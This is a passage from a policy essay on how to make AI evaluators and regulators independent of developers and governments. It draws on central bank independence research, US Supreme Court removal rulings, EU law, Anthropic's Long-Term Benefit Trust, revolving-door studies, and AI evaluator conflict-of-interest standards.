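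The "final word" matters more for AI than its weight in the index suggests. A central bank scores 1 if it resolves any conflict over its legal objectives, 0.60 if a joint council does, 0.20 if the executive does but must follow due process and may face a protest from the bank, and 0 if the executive has unconditional priority.

To score an AI overseer on the policy group, we can drop the question about the bank's role in the government's budget, which has no real AI equivalent, and share out its weight among the other questions, as Cukierman and colleagues do when an entry is missing. The final word then counts for two-thirds of the group's score, and who sets policy counts for one-third. An evaluator that only advises a developer, which can then decide as it likes, scores 0.33 × 1/3, or 0.11. If the developer had to hear the evaluator out and allow a protest before overriding it, the score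 would rise to 0.24. An overseer that set the conditions for release alone and had the final word on them would score 1.

The step from 0.11 to 0.24 is probably more important than its small size on the scale implies. Lohmann's costly override restrains a creator only if outsiders learn about the disagreement, so a right to protest in public could matter a lot.

### Whether the laws lowered inflation

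Cukierman and colleagues compared inflation with legal scores from 1950 to 1989, treating each country in each decade as one observation. To keep a few cases of extreme inflation from dominating the results, they converted the inflation rate π to

D = π/(1 + π)

which is the share of its value that money loses in a year. With inflation of 100%, for example, D is 0.5.

In industrial countries, a rise in the legal score from 0 to 1 went with a fall of 0.06 in D. The difference between Belgium's score (0.17) and West Germany's (0.69) therefore corresponded to a difference of about 0.03 in D, or roughly three percentage points of inflation. In developing countries, the legal score showed no relationship with inflation. Peru scored a respectable 0.43 in the 1980s, yet its inflation averaged more than 100% a year over the decade. How often governments replaced the governor predicted inflation in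 these countries much better than the law did.

Japan was an exception in the other direction. Its central bank scored only 0.18, yet inflation averaged 3%, which Cukierman and colleagues attribute to a finance ministry that was unusually hostile to inflation. A creator that already shares the overseer's goals needs little restraint, but outsiders can't be sure it will continue to share them.

Cukierman and colleagues found that in industrial countries, the legal limits on lending predicted inflation about as well as the whole index. The rules on the chief executive, policy formulation and objectives added nothing significant. Those rules may still matter, because countries with one kind of protection often had others, which makes their effects hard to separate. But the result suggests that a ban on a specific act, which outsiders can check, may be more effective than job security for the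 person expected to object. The AI equivalent might be a law that forbids releasing a model while a serious finding is unresolved.

The newer evidence seems to conflict. Jung and colleagues found that legal independence improves monetary discipline, while Baumann and colleagues estimated that its effect on inflation is almost exactly zero.

| | Jung and colleagues | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
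| Coverage | 155 countries, 1972–2023 | 60 countries, 1998–2010 |
| Independence | A score from 0 to 1, based on 42 criteria | Yes or no, with the line at 0.45 |
| Outcome | Money growth beyond real economic growth; distance of inflation from its target | Inflation in 2010 |
| Main finding | Less excess money growth, with the full effect after ten years | 0.01 percentage points more inflation (95% interval: −1.48 to 1.50) |

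Countries don't adopt these laws at random, so both teams had to separate the effect of the law from the reasons for passing it. Jung and colleagues used pressure from neighbouring countries, since governments often reform their central bank after others in the region have done so. If a neighbour's law affects a country's money growth only by prompting such a reform, the effect of the law can be estimated from the reforms prompted this way. That assumption may not hold, because countries in a region sometimes fight inflation together, as European countries did before adopting the euro, and some of the improvement might have come anyway.

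Baumann and colleagues instead mapped in detail what causes what in an economy, and used the map to decide which differences between countries to adjust for, including past inflation, political institutions and political stability. They then estimated how inflation in 2010 would have differed if every country, rather than none, had had an independent central bank from 1998 to 2008. Their estimate depends on the map being right. Under other assumptions they found reductions of up to 0.6 percentage points, which is not trivial when median inflation in the period was about 4%.

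The different periods studied explain much of the disagreement. When Jung and colleagues split their sample, they found the effect mainly in the years up to 2000, when many countries were bringing down high inflation. Baumann and colleagues' data start in 1998, so they mainly cover years in which Jung and colleagues also found little effect.

The yes-or-no coding probably also hides some of the effect. A country that moves from 0.46 to 0.80 counts as unchanged, while one that moves from 0.44 to 0.46 counts as a full change. The outcomes differ too, because money growth and inflation have become less closely linked in recent decades. Baumann and colleagues' interval includes a fall of nearly one and a half points, so their result is weak evidence that independence has no effect.

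The size of the effect Jung and colleagues found is also uncertain, so it is safer to rely on its direction. They report a 21% reduction in excess money growth after ten years for a "one-percentage increase" in the index. But when they compared countries that made large reforms with countries that made none, they found a reduction of only 2–3%, even though these reforms raised the score by at least 4.6 points. They say the bigger figure reflects several reforms in a row, but this doesn't seem enough to explain the gap.

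Two of their more detailed results matter for AI. The effect came mainly from the rules on policy and conflict resolution, on objectives and on lending to the government. Protection for the governor and board was again not among the main drivers. The effect was also significant only in democracies, which makes sense if a law restrains a government only where someone can enforce it. They found stronger effects in developing and emerging economies than in advanced ones, the reverse of the 1992 result. Advanced countries may have had less to gain, since most already had high scores by then.

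Even if all of this carried over to AI, a ten-year wait would be a problem, because a developer may release several generations of models in that time. An AI overseer might earn trust faster than a central bank, because it makes more decisions that people can observe, but nothing in this research shows that it would.

### Laws that change

Legislatures can remove legal protection by changing the law. Romelli (2024), in *Trends in central bank independence*, reviewed legislation in 155 countries from 1923 to 2023 and found 370 reforms that changed a central bank's legal independence. About a quarter of them (91) reduced it, and the other 279 increased it. Since 2016, Romelli counts 35 increases and only 7 reductions, even though politicians have complained more loudly about interest rates.

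In 2010, a single reform raised the score of the Central Bank of West African States from 0.36 to 0.81, and the average for low-income countries is now almost the same as for high-income ones. International lenders have often pressed governments for such reforms. A government that passes a law to satisfy a lender may not want the restraint, and governments sometimes regain control through political appointments. AI laws could follow the same pattern if governments adopt them to satisfy trading partners or reassure investors.

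### A testing institute without a statute

The US AI Safety Institute shows how easily a government can change an overseer that has no such law. The Commerce Department set it up in November 2023, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, but Congress had not passed a law creating it. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and that June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become CAISI.

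The new centre kept much of the old one's technical work, including voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber and biological risks. But the department, without needing a vote in Congress, dropped the word "safety" from the name and gave the centre the further task of defending American companies against foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome.

On the 1992 scale, the institute's head would score zero for term, appointment and dismissal. These scores don't show that anyone has changed the institute's findings, and an elected government is entitled to its own priorities. Still, anyone who relied on the institute in 2024 depended on the goodwill of the next commerce secretary.

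A statute would have made the change harder. If Congress had set the institute's purpose, the tests it must run and its duty to publish the results, the secretary would have needed a new law to drop them. But if the institute also had power to give orders, Congress probably could not now protect its head from dismissal by the president.

### Slaughter and Cook

The Federal Trade Commission enforces American competition and consumer law. It has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and a 1914 law allowed the president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. He told them that keeping them on would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

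Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter*, holding by six votes to three that the 1914 restriction violates the separation of powers. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss anyone exercising part of it to remain answerable for their actions. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners and, by extension, the heads of many other agencies.

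The majority did not fully define executive power, but what they described covers almost any serious regulator. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), executive power includes making binding rules for private parties, deciding cases against them within the agency, and suing them in federal court on behalf of the United States. The president can probably now dismiss the leaders of dozens of agencies at will.

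On the same day, the justices ruled by five votes to four in *Trump v. Cook* that Lisa Cook could stay on as a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, while her case continued. Federal Reserve governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only for cause. In August 2025, President Trump had said he was removing Cook, whose term runs until 2038, over alleged false statements on mortgage applications. As Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) explains, Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, and the president had given her none of these.

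The governor's victory was narrow. Semafor's *Supreme Court says Trump can’t fire Fed governor — for now* quotes Justice Kavanaugh as writing that the ruling does not decide whether the president may lawfully remove her for cause. She could still lose the post if a court later accepts that the mortgage allegations are true and serious enough. But the majority rejected the government's arguments that courts cannot review the president's reasons and that any concern about a governor's fitness counts as cause. If either argument had succeeded, a for-cause rule would offer very little protection.

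In *SCOTUS*, the law firm Jones Day describes the exception for the Federal Reserve as narrow. The majority based it on a long American tradition of keeping monetary policy away from politicians, and AI oversight has no such tradition. Congress could not get around this by assigning AI oversight to the Federal Reserve, because the majority said that Congress may not give it regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

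The two cases also show that it matters who holds the office during a lawsuit. Cook kept working because the courts blocked her dismissal early in the case. Slaughter had won in the lower court, but the Supreme Court suspended that order, so she was out of office while it considered the case. For an AI overseer, this could matter more than the final judgment. If the government dismisses the head a week before a dangerous model is released, a court victory a year later comes too late to affect the release.

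### What an American AI regulator can still have

Under the rulings, Congress can create a regulator that gives orders, but the president can dismiss its head. Congress can also try to create a body that only investigates and reports, with leaders who are protected from dismissal. The *Slaughter* majority accepted that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, but it did not rule on offices that don't.

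The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, is an example of a legally protected investigator. Its head serves a 15-year term, and the president alone cannot dismiss them. An AI testing office on this model could examine systems and publish its findings with little fear of retaliation from the White House. It would depend on Congress, however, and could not stop the release of an AI system.

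Members of Congress have so far focused on giving an AI regulator power. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which was law in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
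- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Blocking a company's product is executive power on any reading of *Slaughter*. A regulator within the Commerce Department also answers to a secretary whom the president can dismiss. Suppose Congress still gave the regulator's head every protection that the imaginary commissioner has. If the courts struck down the dismissal rule, the score for that feature would fall from 0.83 to 0 and the average from 0.895 to 0.69. The average would still be high, but the regulator's head would no longer be independent by Adrian and colleagues' test.

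Lower-ranking officials may keep some protection. The justices did not decide whether the president can directly dismiss *inferior officers*, who work under the head of an agency, or what happens to the job security of ordinary civil servants. The evaluators that the SAFE AI Act would send into companies might fall into one of these categories. Congress could probably give them some job security at first, but it couldn't guarantee that the courts would uphold it.

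According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress can still require Senate approval of appointments, a minimum number of members present before a commission acts, or more than a simple majority for its decisions. On a commission divided between the parties, a supermajority rule would force the president's side to win over at least one opponent.

These tools mostly stop an agency from acting, so their value depends on whether developers can release models in the meantime. If developers may release models unless a commission votes to block them, a president who wants no interference can dismiss a few members, leaving too few to vote, and the models go on sale. If every release legally requires the commission's approval, the same dismissals would hold up all new models until the Senate confirmed replacements. The approval rule in the MONITOR Act would therefore make a quorum requirement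 much more useful, though a president could still fill the commission with people who approve everything.

Congress may also be unable to take back powers it gives an agency. Justice Gorsuch pointed out in *Slaughter* that a president would probably veto a law reducing an agency's powers, so Congress might need a two-thirds majority in both houses to pass it. Legislators who create a strong AI regulator under a president they trust are also creating it for that president's successors. Dismissal protection used to reduce this form of time inconsistency.

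States could still protect their own regulators from dismissal, because *Slaughter* concerns the president's powers under the federal constitution. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. A protected state regulator, or a private auditor with a state licence, could still contradict a developer after a president had replaced the head of the federal regulator. It might lack access to classified evidence or authority to act outside its state, but the White House could not dismiss its head.

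### "Complete independence" in Europe

By contrast, European Union law requires national data protection authorities to act with "complete independence", and the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this strictly.

In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the judges ruled against German states that had kept the authorities supervising private companies under government scrutiny. The Commission only had to show a risk of political influence, not actual interference, because an authority that expects interference may comply in advance, as Lohmann's central banker does.

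In *Commission v Austria* (2012), the judges found that Austria's data protection authority was not sufficiently independent, even though the law freed its members from instructions. The official who managed its daily business was a civil servant with a government superior, its staff worked for the Federal Chancellery, and the chancellor had an unconditional right to information about its work.

*Commission v Hungary* (2014) comes closest to what happened to the American institute. Hungary replaced its data protection office with a new authority and ended the supervisor's six-year term early. The government presented this as a reorganisation. The judges accepted that a country may reorganise its authorities, but held that it must let the current head finish the term or follow the legal rules for ending it. Without this requirement, a government could get around any dismissal rule by abolishing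 the office and opening another under a new name. But the judgment came only in April 2014, more than two years after the supervisor had left office.

The EU's AI Act sets a lower standard for most of the authorities that enforce it. National authorities must exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and governments must give them adequate resources. But the Act sets no general minimum term for their heads and no general limits on dismissal, whereas EU data protection law has both. The stricter conditions apply to the authorities that supervise certain sensitive uses where the government itself is being supervised, such as high-risk AI in policing, border control and the courts.

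The European Commission enforces the Act's rules on the most powerful general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Commission's members must be independent of national governments, and a developer cannot withdraw the Office's legal powers as it can withdraw an invited evaluator's access. But the Office is part of the Commission, which also promotes Europe's AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States. If those aims conflicted with a safety finding, the Office's staff would have no separate legal status to protect them from the Commission.

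## Who appoints and staffs the overseer

A law can set how long the head of an overseer serves and what would justify dismissal, but someone still has to choose that person. A government that can no longer give its central bank orders can still appoint a governor who will do what it wants without being told. Similarly, an evaluator with a charter that protects its independence may employ people who used to work for the developer or hope to work there next.

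### Governors chosen for loyalty

*(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) studies 316 appointments of central bank governors in 57 countries between January 1985 and January 2020. It calls an appointment politically motivated if the choice favours someone likely to be more loyal to the executive than to the bank's mandate. Nobody can observe loyalty directly, so the paper combines three kinds of evidence about each governor at the time of appointment.

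- *Biography.* They recorded whether the governor came straight from a job in the executive, shared the ruling party's politics, or had friends or family in government. They also recorded the governor's education and experience, and whether the previous governor had left under pressure.
- *Press coverage.* They looked at how the international press judged the governor's political independence.
- *Expert opinion.* They sent a survey to 587 academics in macroeconomics and finance, and 289 answered for their own countries.

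The index runs from 0 to 1, and governors who looked more independent score higher. If legal reforms worked as intended, countries that strengthened their laws should have started appointing governors with higher scores. But the researchers found no discernible relation between reforms and scores, even for reforms that dealt specifically with how governors are appointed, how long they serve and who can dismiss them. This held in both developed and developing countries, and also when the researchers used reforms in neighbouring countries to isolate the effect of the law, as Jung and colleagues did.

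Stronger legal protection for the governor was associated with more political appointments when a central bank had gained more control over policy or its own finances, and its operations had become less transparent. The pattern was weaker in countries under outside constraints, such as those applying to join the European Union or borrowing under an International Monetary Fund programme.

The appointments seem to have mattered for policy. Inflation was lower and closer to target under governors who looked independent when appointed. Their countries were also less likely to have a currency or sovereign debt crisis. An earlier version of the study (Ioannidou, Kokas and colleagues, 2023) reproduced a well-known result from the early 1990s that countries whose central banks were more independent by law had lower inflation. With later years added, this correlation fell to nearly zero, but the correlation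 between inflation and the study's appointment index remained.

These results are correlations, and a country that appoints cronies to its central bank may have other problems that cause inflation. Hindsight could also bias the survey. An academic who remembers a governor giving in to the government may now recall the appointment as political, which would make the index look better at predicting behaviour than it is. The biographical facts are less vulnerable to this, and Ioannidou and colleagues also found no link between the law and any single component of the index. But the sample contains only five or six appointments per country, too few to show much about any one reform. The 2023 version's more cautious wording, that appointments "may have become more political" after banks gained independence, seems about right.

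Appointing an ally doesn't always give a leader control, either. President Trump appointed Jerome Powell to chair the Federal Reserve, then repeatedly threatened to fire him when the Fed raised interest rates in 2018. Governments can also pressure a central bank governor they can't replace. In Greece, prosecutors charged the governor's wife, which many people saw as an attempt to make him resign. A court eventually acquitted her.

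### The seesaw effect

*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (2008), by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, Pablo Querubín and James Robinson, argues that bad policies usually exist because they serve somebody powerful. If a reform takes away one means of pursuing such a policy but leaves the same people in power with the same aims, they may turn to another. The paper calls this the *seesaw effect*. In its data, some countries that reduced inflation by making the central bank independent then increased government spending, which is another way to reward supporters.

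They also expected reform to help most in countries with moderate constraints on those in power, because policy is already fairly good where constraints are strong, and the government ignores the new law where constraints are weak.

Making a central bank more independent gives the government more reason to want a loyal governor. Suppose the government and the bank disagree about 100 decisions, and a weak law lets the government order the result it wants in 90 of them. In the other ten, an independent governor gives way three times and a loyal one eight times. The government gets its way 93 times with the independent governor and 98 times with the loyal one, so it has little reason to fight over the appointment. If a new law forbids orders altogether, the independent governor gives way 30 times in 100 and the loyal one 80 times. Appointing the loyal governor now wins the government 50 more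 decisions, up from five under the weak law.

The reform in this example still achieves something, because the ally refuses 20 times, whereas under the old law the government failed to get its way only twice. But it would have achieved much more with an independent governor. The designers of an AI overseer should therefore expect the fight over appointments to get worse as the overseer gains power. Few politicians will bother to capture a testing institute that only writes reports, but if the institute could block a $10 billion product, the developer and the White House would both care a great deal about who ran it.

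Transparency and outside constraints may limit this. An AI evaluator, however, works largely with confidential evidence, so it is closer to the opaque central banks in the study than to the open ones. A government joining the European Union faces an outside constraint because it has to satisfy officials whom it did not appoint and whose approval it badly wants. An insurer, or a state whose licence a developer needs, might constrain the developer in a similar way if it checked the overseer's appointees as well as its charter.

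### Taking the choice away from the executive

Another remedy is to give the choice to someone else. Sultan Mehmood tested this in *The Impact of Presidential Appointment of Judges* (2022), using a 2010 constitutional amendment in Pakistan that moved the selection of judges from the president to a commission led by senior judges. Much else in Pakistan was changing at the time, so simply comparing court rulings before and after 2010 would prove little. Mehmood instead used the rule that provincial High Court judges must retire at 62. Courts that happened to have older judges in 2010 had more vacancies soon afterwards, so the new selection method affected them sooner.

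An example with invented figures illustrates Mehmood's reasoning. Suppose two courts have ten judges each, and six judges in the first court but only one in the second reach the retirement age of 62 within three years. The commission will then have chosen 60% of the first court and 10% of the second. If the government's success rate has fallen by 6 percentage points in the first court and 1 point in the second, a 50-point difference in the share of new judges corresponds to a 5-point difference in the fall. Replacing a whole court would therefore reduce the government's success rate by about 10 points. The judges' ages in 2010 had nothing to do with the reform, so they should be unrelated to other reasons for the government to lose.

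Mehmood found that courts ruled for the government less often after the commission began choosing their judges. The change was clearest in politically sensitive cases, such as disputes over land the government had taken. The quality of decisions also seems to have improved, which suggests that the new judges were not simply biased against the state.

This evidence is stronger than that from the central bank studies because the study design is closer to an experiment. But it covers only Pakistan, where parliament changed the reform in October 2024 by adding politicians to the commission and letting a parliamentary committee choose the chief justice from the three most senior judges.

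Changing how judges are selected may not be enough without other protections. James Melton and Tom Ginsburg, in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?* (2014), compared constitutions around the world on six protections:

- a statement that courts are independent
- long terms for judges
- a selection procedure that involves more than one body
- a removal procedure that does the same
- limited grounds for removal
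- protected salaries

They then looked at how independent the courts were in practice. Only the rules on selection and removal seemed to help, and they worked in combination. This makes sense because a president who chose a judge for loyalty doesn't need to threaten dismissal, and a judge whom peers chose for integrity may still give way if the president can remove them next week.

This finding is discouraging for an American AI regulator. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the regulator could probably have only half of this combination, with a head who is approved by the Senate but not protected from dismissal. Melton and Ginsburg's evidence is weaker than Mehmood's, though, because countries that write careful rules for their judges probably also differ from others in ways that make their courts more independent.

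### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Private companies can combine the two protections as they like. Anthropic has gone further than most AI developers with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect directors.

Anthropic chose the first five trustees itself, after a search of about a year, before announcing the trust in 2023. Trustees were to serve one-year terms and elect their successors. A one-year term scores zero on the scale that Cukierman and colleagues use for central bankers. This may matter less than it seems to, because a short term is dangerous mainly when the person being watched controls renewal, and here the other trustees decide on renewal, not Anthropic's managers.

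The trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), which describes the company's October filing to sell shares to the public. The trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. The seven co-founders, through their own company, hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on almost all other shareholder matters. They lose this control if the number of co-founders in that company stays below three for 90 days. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing the vote.

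The founders can't choose most of the directors who supervise them, but they control most other shareholder decisions. The trust's independence depends a lot on who can change its terms. Its power has no end date, but it can be amended. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, most changes needed the trustees' agreement, but a "failsafe" let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without it. Anthropic explained the failsafe as a precaution, since the structure was experimental.

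If that failsafe still applies and the founders' share counts in the vote, the founders could block any change to the trust but could not make one alone. They would start with 50.1% of the votes, so if an amendment needs 75%, they would need another 24.9 points, or about half of everyone else's votes. If it needs 85%, they would need about 70% of everyone else's. The trust would therefore be well protected from outside investors who wanted faster profits, but less so from the founders acting together with a group of friendly investors.

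Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, a form of peer selection like Pakistan's. But Pakistan's senior judges belonged to a large profession with its own standards and ruled in public, whereas Anthropic itself picked the first five trustees. People who choose their successors tend to choose people like themselves, so the founders' preferences in 2023 could last for a long time.

Trustees chosen by the founders can hold them to their original views, which is good if the purpose is what Conti-Brown calls Odyssean. But this reassures only people who trusted the founders in the first place. Someone who thought Anthropic's ideas about safety were wrong in 2023 would not expect trustees chosen by Anthropic to correct them.

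The seesaw effect also applies here. Managers who can't choose the directors can still influence what the directors know, since a board that meets a few times a year gets most of its information from management. Managers also have the staff's loyalty. OpenAI's board lost its fight with Sam Altman in 2023 after almost all of the company's employees threatened to leave. Anthropic's trust and its directors have not publicly gone through a conflict of that kind, so the trust's independence in practice remains largely untested.

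### Officials who hope for a job in the industry

People well below board level do most oversight, and many of them will work for a developer at some point. Economists have two opposing theories of what this *revolving door* does, each supported by good studies. One is that officials go easy on companies that might hire them. The other is that they work harder and act more strictly, because an employer will pay more for someone with a reputation for expertise.

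Rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its debts, and their analysts sometimes leave to work for a company they have been rating. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), by Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia, compared these analysts' ratings with the ratings that other agencies gave the same companies. Before changing jobs, the analysts inflated their ratings of their future employers but not their ratings of other companies.

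Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found a similar result for American patent examiners in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018). Examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them and to other firms that might plausibly have hired them, so the effect did not depend on an actual job offer.

The main contrary finding comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal, 2015) tracked the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had, on the whole, been more aggressive while in government. For example, their cases recovered more in damages and more often named the chief executive as a defendant.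 The paper also found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

The studies may conflict less than they appear to, because the future employers were different. The SEC's lawyers went to law firms, which were not the targets of their cases and wanted people who knew how to win them. The credit analysts went to companies they had rated, which benefited directly from generous ratings. This suggests that a job at the company under evaluation is a much greater danger than a job elsewhere in the field.

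AI evaluators could face both incentives at once. A developer's safety team would probably like to hire the person who found the worst flaw in its model, so hope of a job might make an evaluator search harder. But the developer sees the evaluator's findings whether or not the public does. An ambitious evaluator could impress the developer with a thorough private briefing, then publish a mild report that leaves the public less informed. None of these studies tests that possibility, because none separates private findings from published ones.

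### The evaluators' rules for themselves

AI evaluators have started to write their own rules on such conflicts. The main set is *AEF-1*, a standard and checklist published in December 2025 by the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), METR, the research institute RAND and SecureBio were also among the founding members, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes AEF-1 as a test of whether a particular evaluation met minimum conditions of access, resources, analytic autonomy and transparency about methods.

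AEF-1 prohibits the company that provides the AI system from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any equity stake in it held by a competitor of the provider. The checklist includes disclosing whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the provider or a direct competitor.

In its September 2026 letter on embedded evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum went further on some points. It wanted evaluators to mitigate conflicts as well as disclose them, and to refuse any reward that depends on their findings. Individual organisations also have their own rules. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from working on its evaluation. Apollo charges the companies it evaluates but refuses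 grants or investments from them.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that these rules are far too weak. He complains that AEF-1's 39 references almost all concern AI and ignore the large literature on conflicts of interest in fields such as medicine. The most serious problem is the word "simultaneously", because an evaluator who left the company last month, finished a consulting contract with it last week or has a job offer from it today can truthfully answer no.

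| Gap in AEF-1 | Case that Bak-Coleman cites |
|---|---|
| Job talks | One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during an assessment of Anthropic |
| Recent employment | A former OpenAI employee worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI |
| Past consulting | A former OpenAI consultant co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o |
| A competitor's stake | Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026 |

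Other fields have rules for most of these cases. The journal *PNAS* treats a competing interest as relevant if it arose in the 48 months before submission. Two American heart associations let an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion of a guideline but not vote on the recommendations concerned.

The evidence on credit analysts suggests that the job talks are the most serious of these cases, because the possible employer was Anthropic, the company under assessment in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the evidence behind the report was open to several interpretations, and Anthropic had most of the key evidence removed from the published version, so readers had to rely heavily on the evaluators' judgement. However, METR disclosed the talks itself, in the list that Bak-Coleman uses as a source. The checklist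 would have missed this conflict, and nothing suggests that the talks changed the report's conclusions.

If Anthropic still holds a stake in Goodfire, Goodfire would have a reason to be too harsh on OpenAI rather than too lenient, and AEF-1 would require it to disclose the stake. The public announcements don't say whether the investment gave Anthropic any control.

### Shared funders

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) also criticizes the evaluators as a group. It traces links between the Forum's twelve members, AI companies and charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has long worried about AI. In this account, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities pay for evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people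 would react if oil companies' investors paid for the groups that monitor oil companies.

METR is a useful test of this argument because its funding rules are strict. It has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free computing credit from them, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. But its listed supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets much of its money from Jaan Tallinn. Both men invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021, and a ban on money from AI companies and their employees doesn't cover money from the companies' investors.

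It isn't obvious what such donors want. Tallinn has spent years warning that AI could cause human extinction, and may well prefer a harsh report on Anthropic to a flattering one. Bak-Coleman offers no evidence that any donor has influenced a finding. The argument is mainly about trust. In its own policy, METR asks staff to imagine publishing the full details of a conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman argues that many outsiders would trust it less if they saw the whole network.

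Using several evaluators makes criticism harder to suppress only if someone would have to influence each of them separately. If they all depend on the same two foundations and hire from the same few companies, one unhappy donor could put pressure on all of them. They may also share blind spots, and so miss the same problems even when no one is trying to influence them. The Forum's letter asks developers to embed several organisations with differing viewpoints and to let them say publicly where they disagree. That would help more if the organisations also had different funders.

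### A small pool of experts

The usual defence of hiring evaluators from AI developers is that there are few other candidates. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI companies and safety officials say the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. If so, strict exclusion rules could keep out the people most likely to notice something wrong.

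Paul Christiano's career shows how small the community is. He led alignment research at OpenAI, then founded the organisation from which METR grew, was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, and became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Curi also reports that he is married to one of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. METR, which investigated the incident, said he joined the board after the investigation ended.

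Ties like these would be a problem for financial auditors. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted. He also notes that METR worked from a shared research centre that hosted AI company staff. But accountancy has hundreds of thousands of qualified people to choose from.

How many qualified people a conflict-of-interest rule excludes depends on how it is written. Suppose 40 people are qualified to lead an evaluation, and 20 of them have worked for one of four developers in the past four years, five at each. A rule that excludes anyone who recently worked for *any* developer removes half the pool from every evaluation, while one that only bars people from evaluating their own former employer removes five, or one in eight. If the narrower rule also counts ties to competitors, as AEF-1's question about current jobs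 does, it excludes the same 20 people as the broad rule, since all four developers compete. One possible remedy, similar to the heart associations' compromise, is to let a competitor's former employees help run the tests but not vote on the conclusions.

A rule on job talks would shrink the pool of evaluators much less than a ban on everyone who has ever worked at a developer, because it would affect only a few people at any time. Evaluators could agree to report any discussion of a job with the company under assessment, leave the team as soon as talks begin, and wait a year or two before joining that company. The waiting period might deter some talented people from becoming evaluators, although they could still take jobs at other developers. So while the small pool is a reasonable argument against the broader ban, it does little to justify ignoring pending offers.

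Hiring from outside the community brings other conflicts of interest. Anthropic is also using Accenture, a large consulting firm, as an evaluator. Accenture has few links to effective altruism, but in December 2025 it formed a business group with Anthropic to sell services built on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. This seems to break the Forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer.

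Governments can also apply conflict-of-interest rules selectively, as the Trump administration may have done when it removed Collin Burns. Curi found that some White House officials already thought the existing evaluators were too close to the leading AI companies, and critics had singled out some evaluators for their links to effective altruism. These concerns may be fair, but almost every expert in the field has worked for a developer, taken money from the same foundations or married someone who has. An official who wants to keep out a troublesome candidate can therefore nearly always find a conflict to cite, and can overlook the same conflict in a candidate they prefer. A written rule that applied to every candidate and set the number of years after which a past job stops counting would make it harder to use conflicts selectively.

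## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Rules about past jobs and job offers do little to keep an evaluator independent if its next contract depends on the company it is evaluating. In most kinds of auditing, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, and AI developers have largely adopted the same arrangement. The best evidence on what happens when someone else chooses and pays comes from factories in western India.

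### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and report to the state's pollution control board.

The safeguards looked strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate from the board every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certificate.

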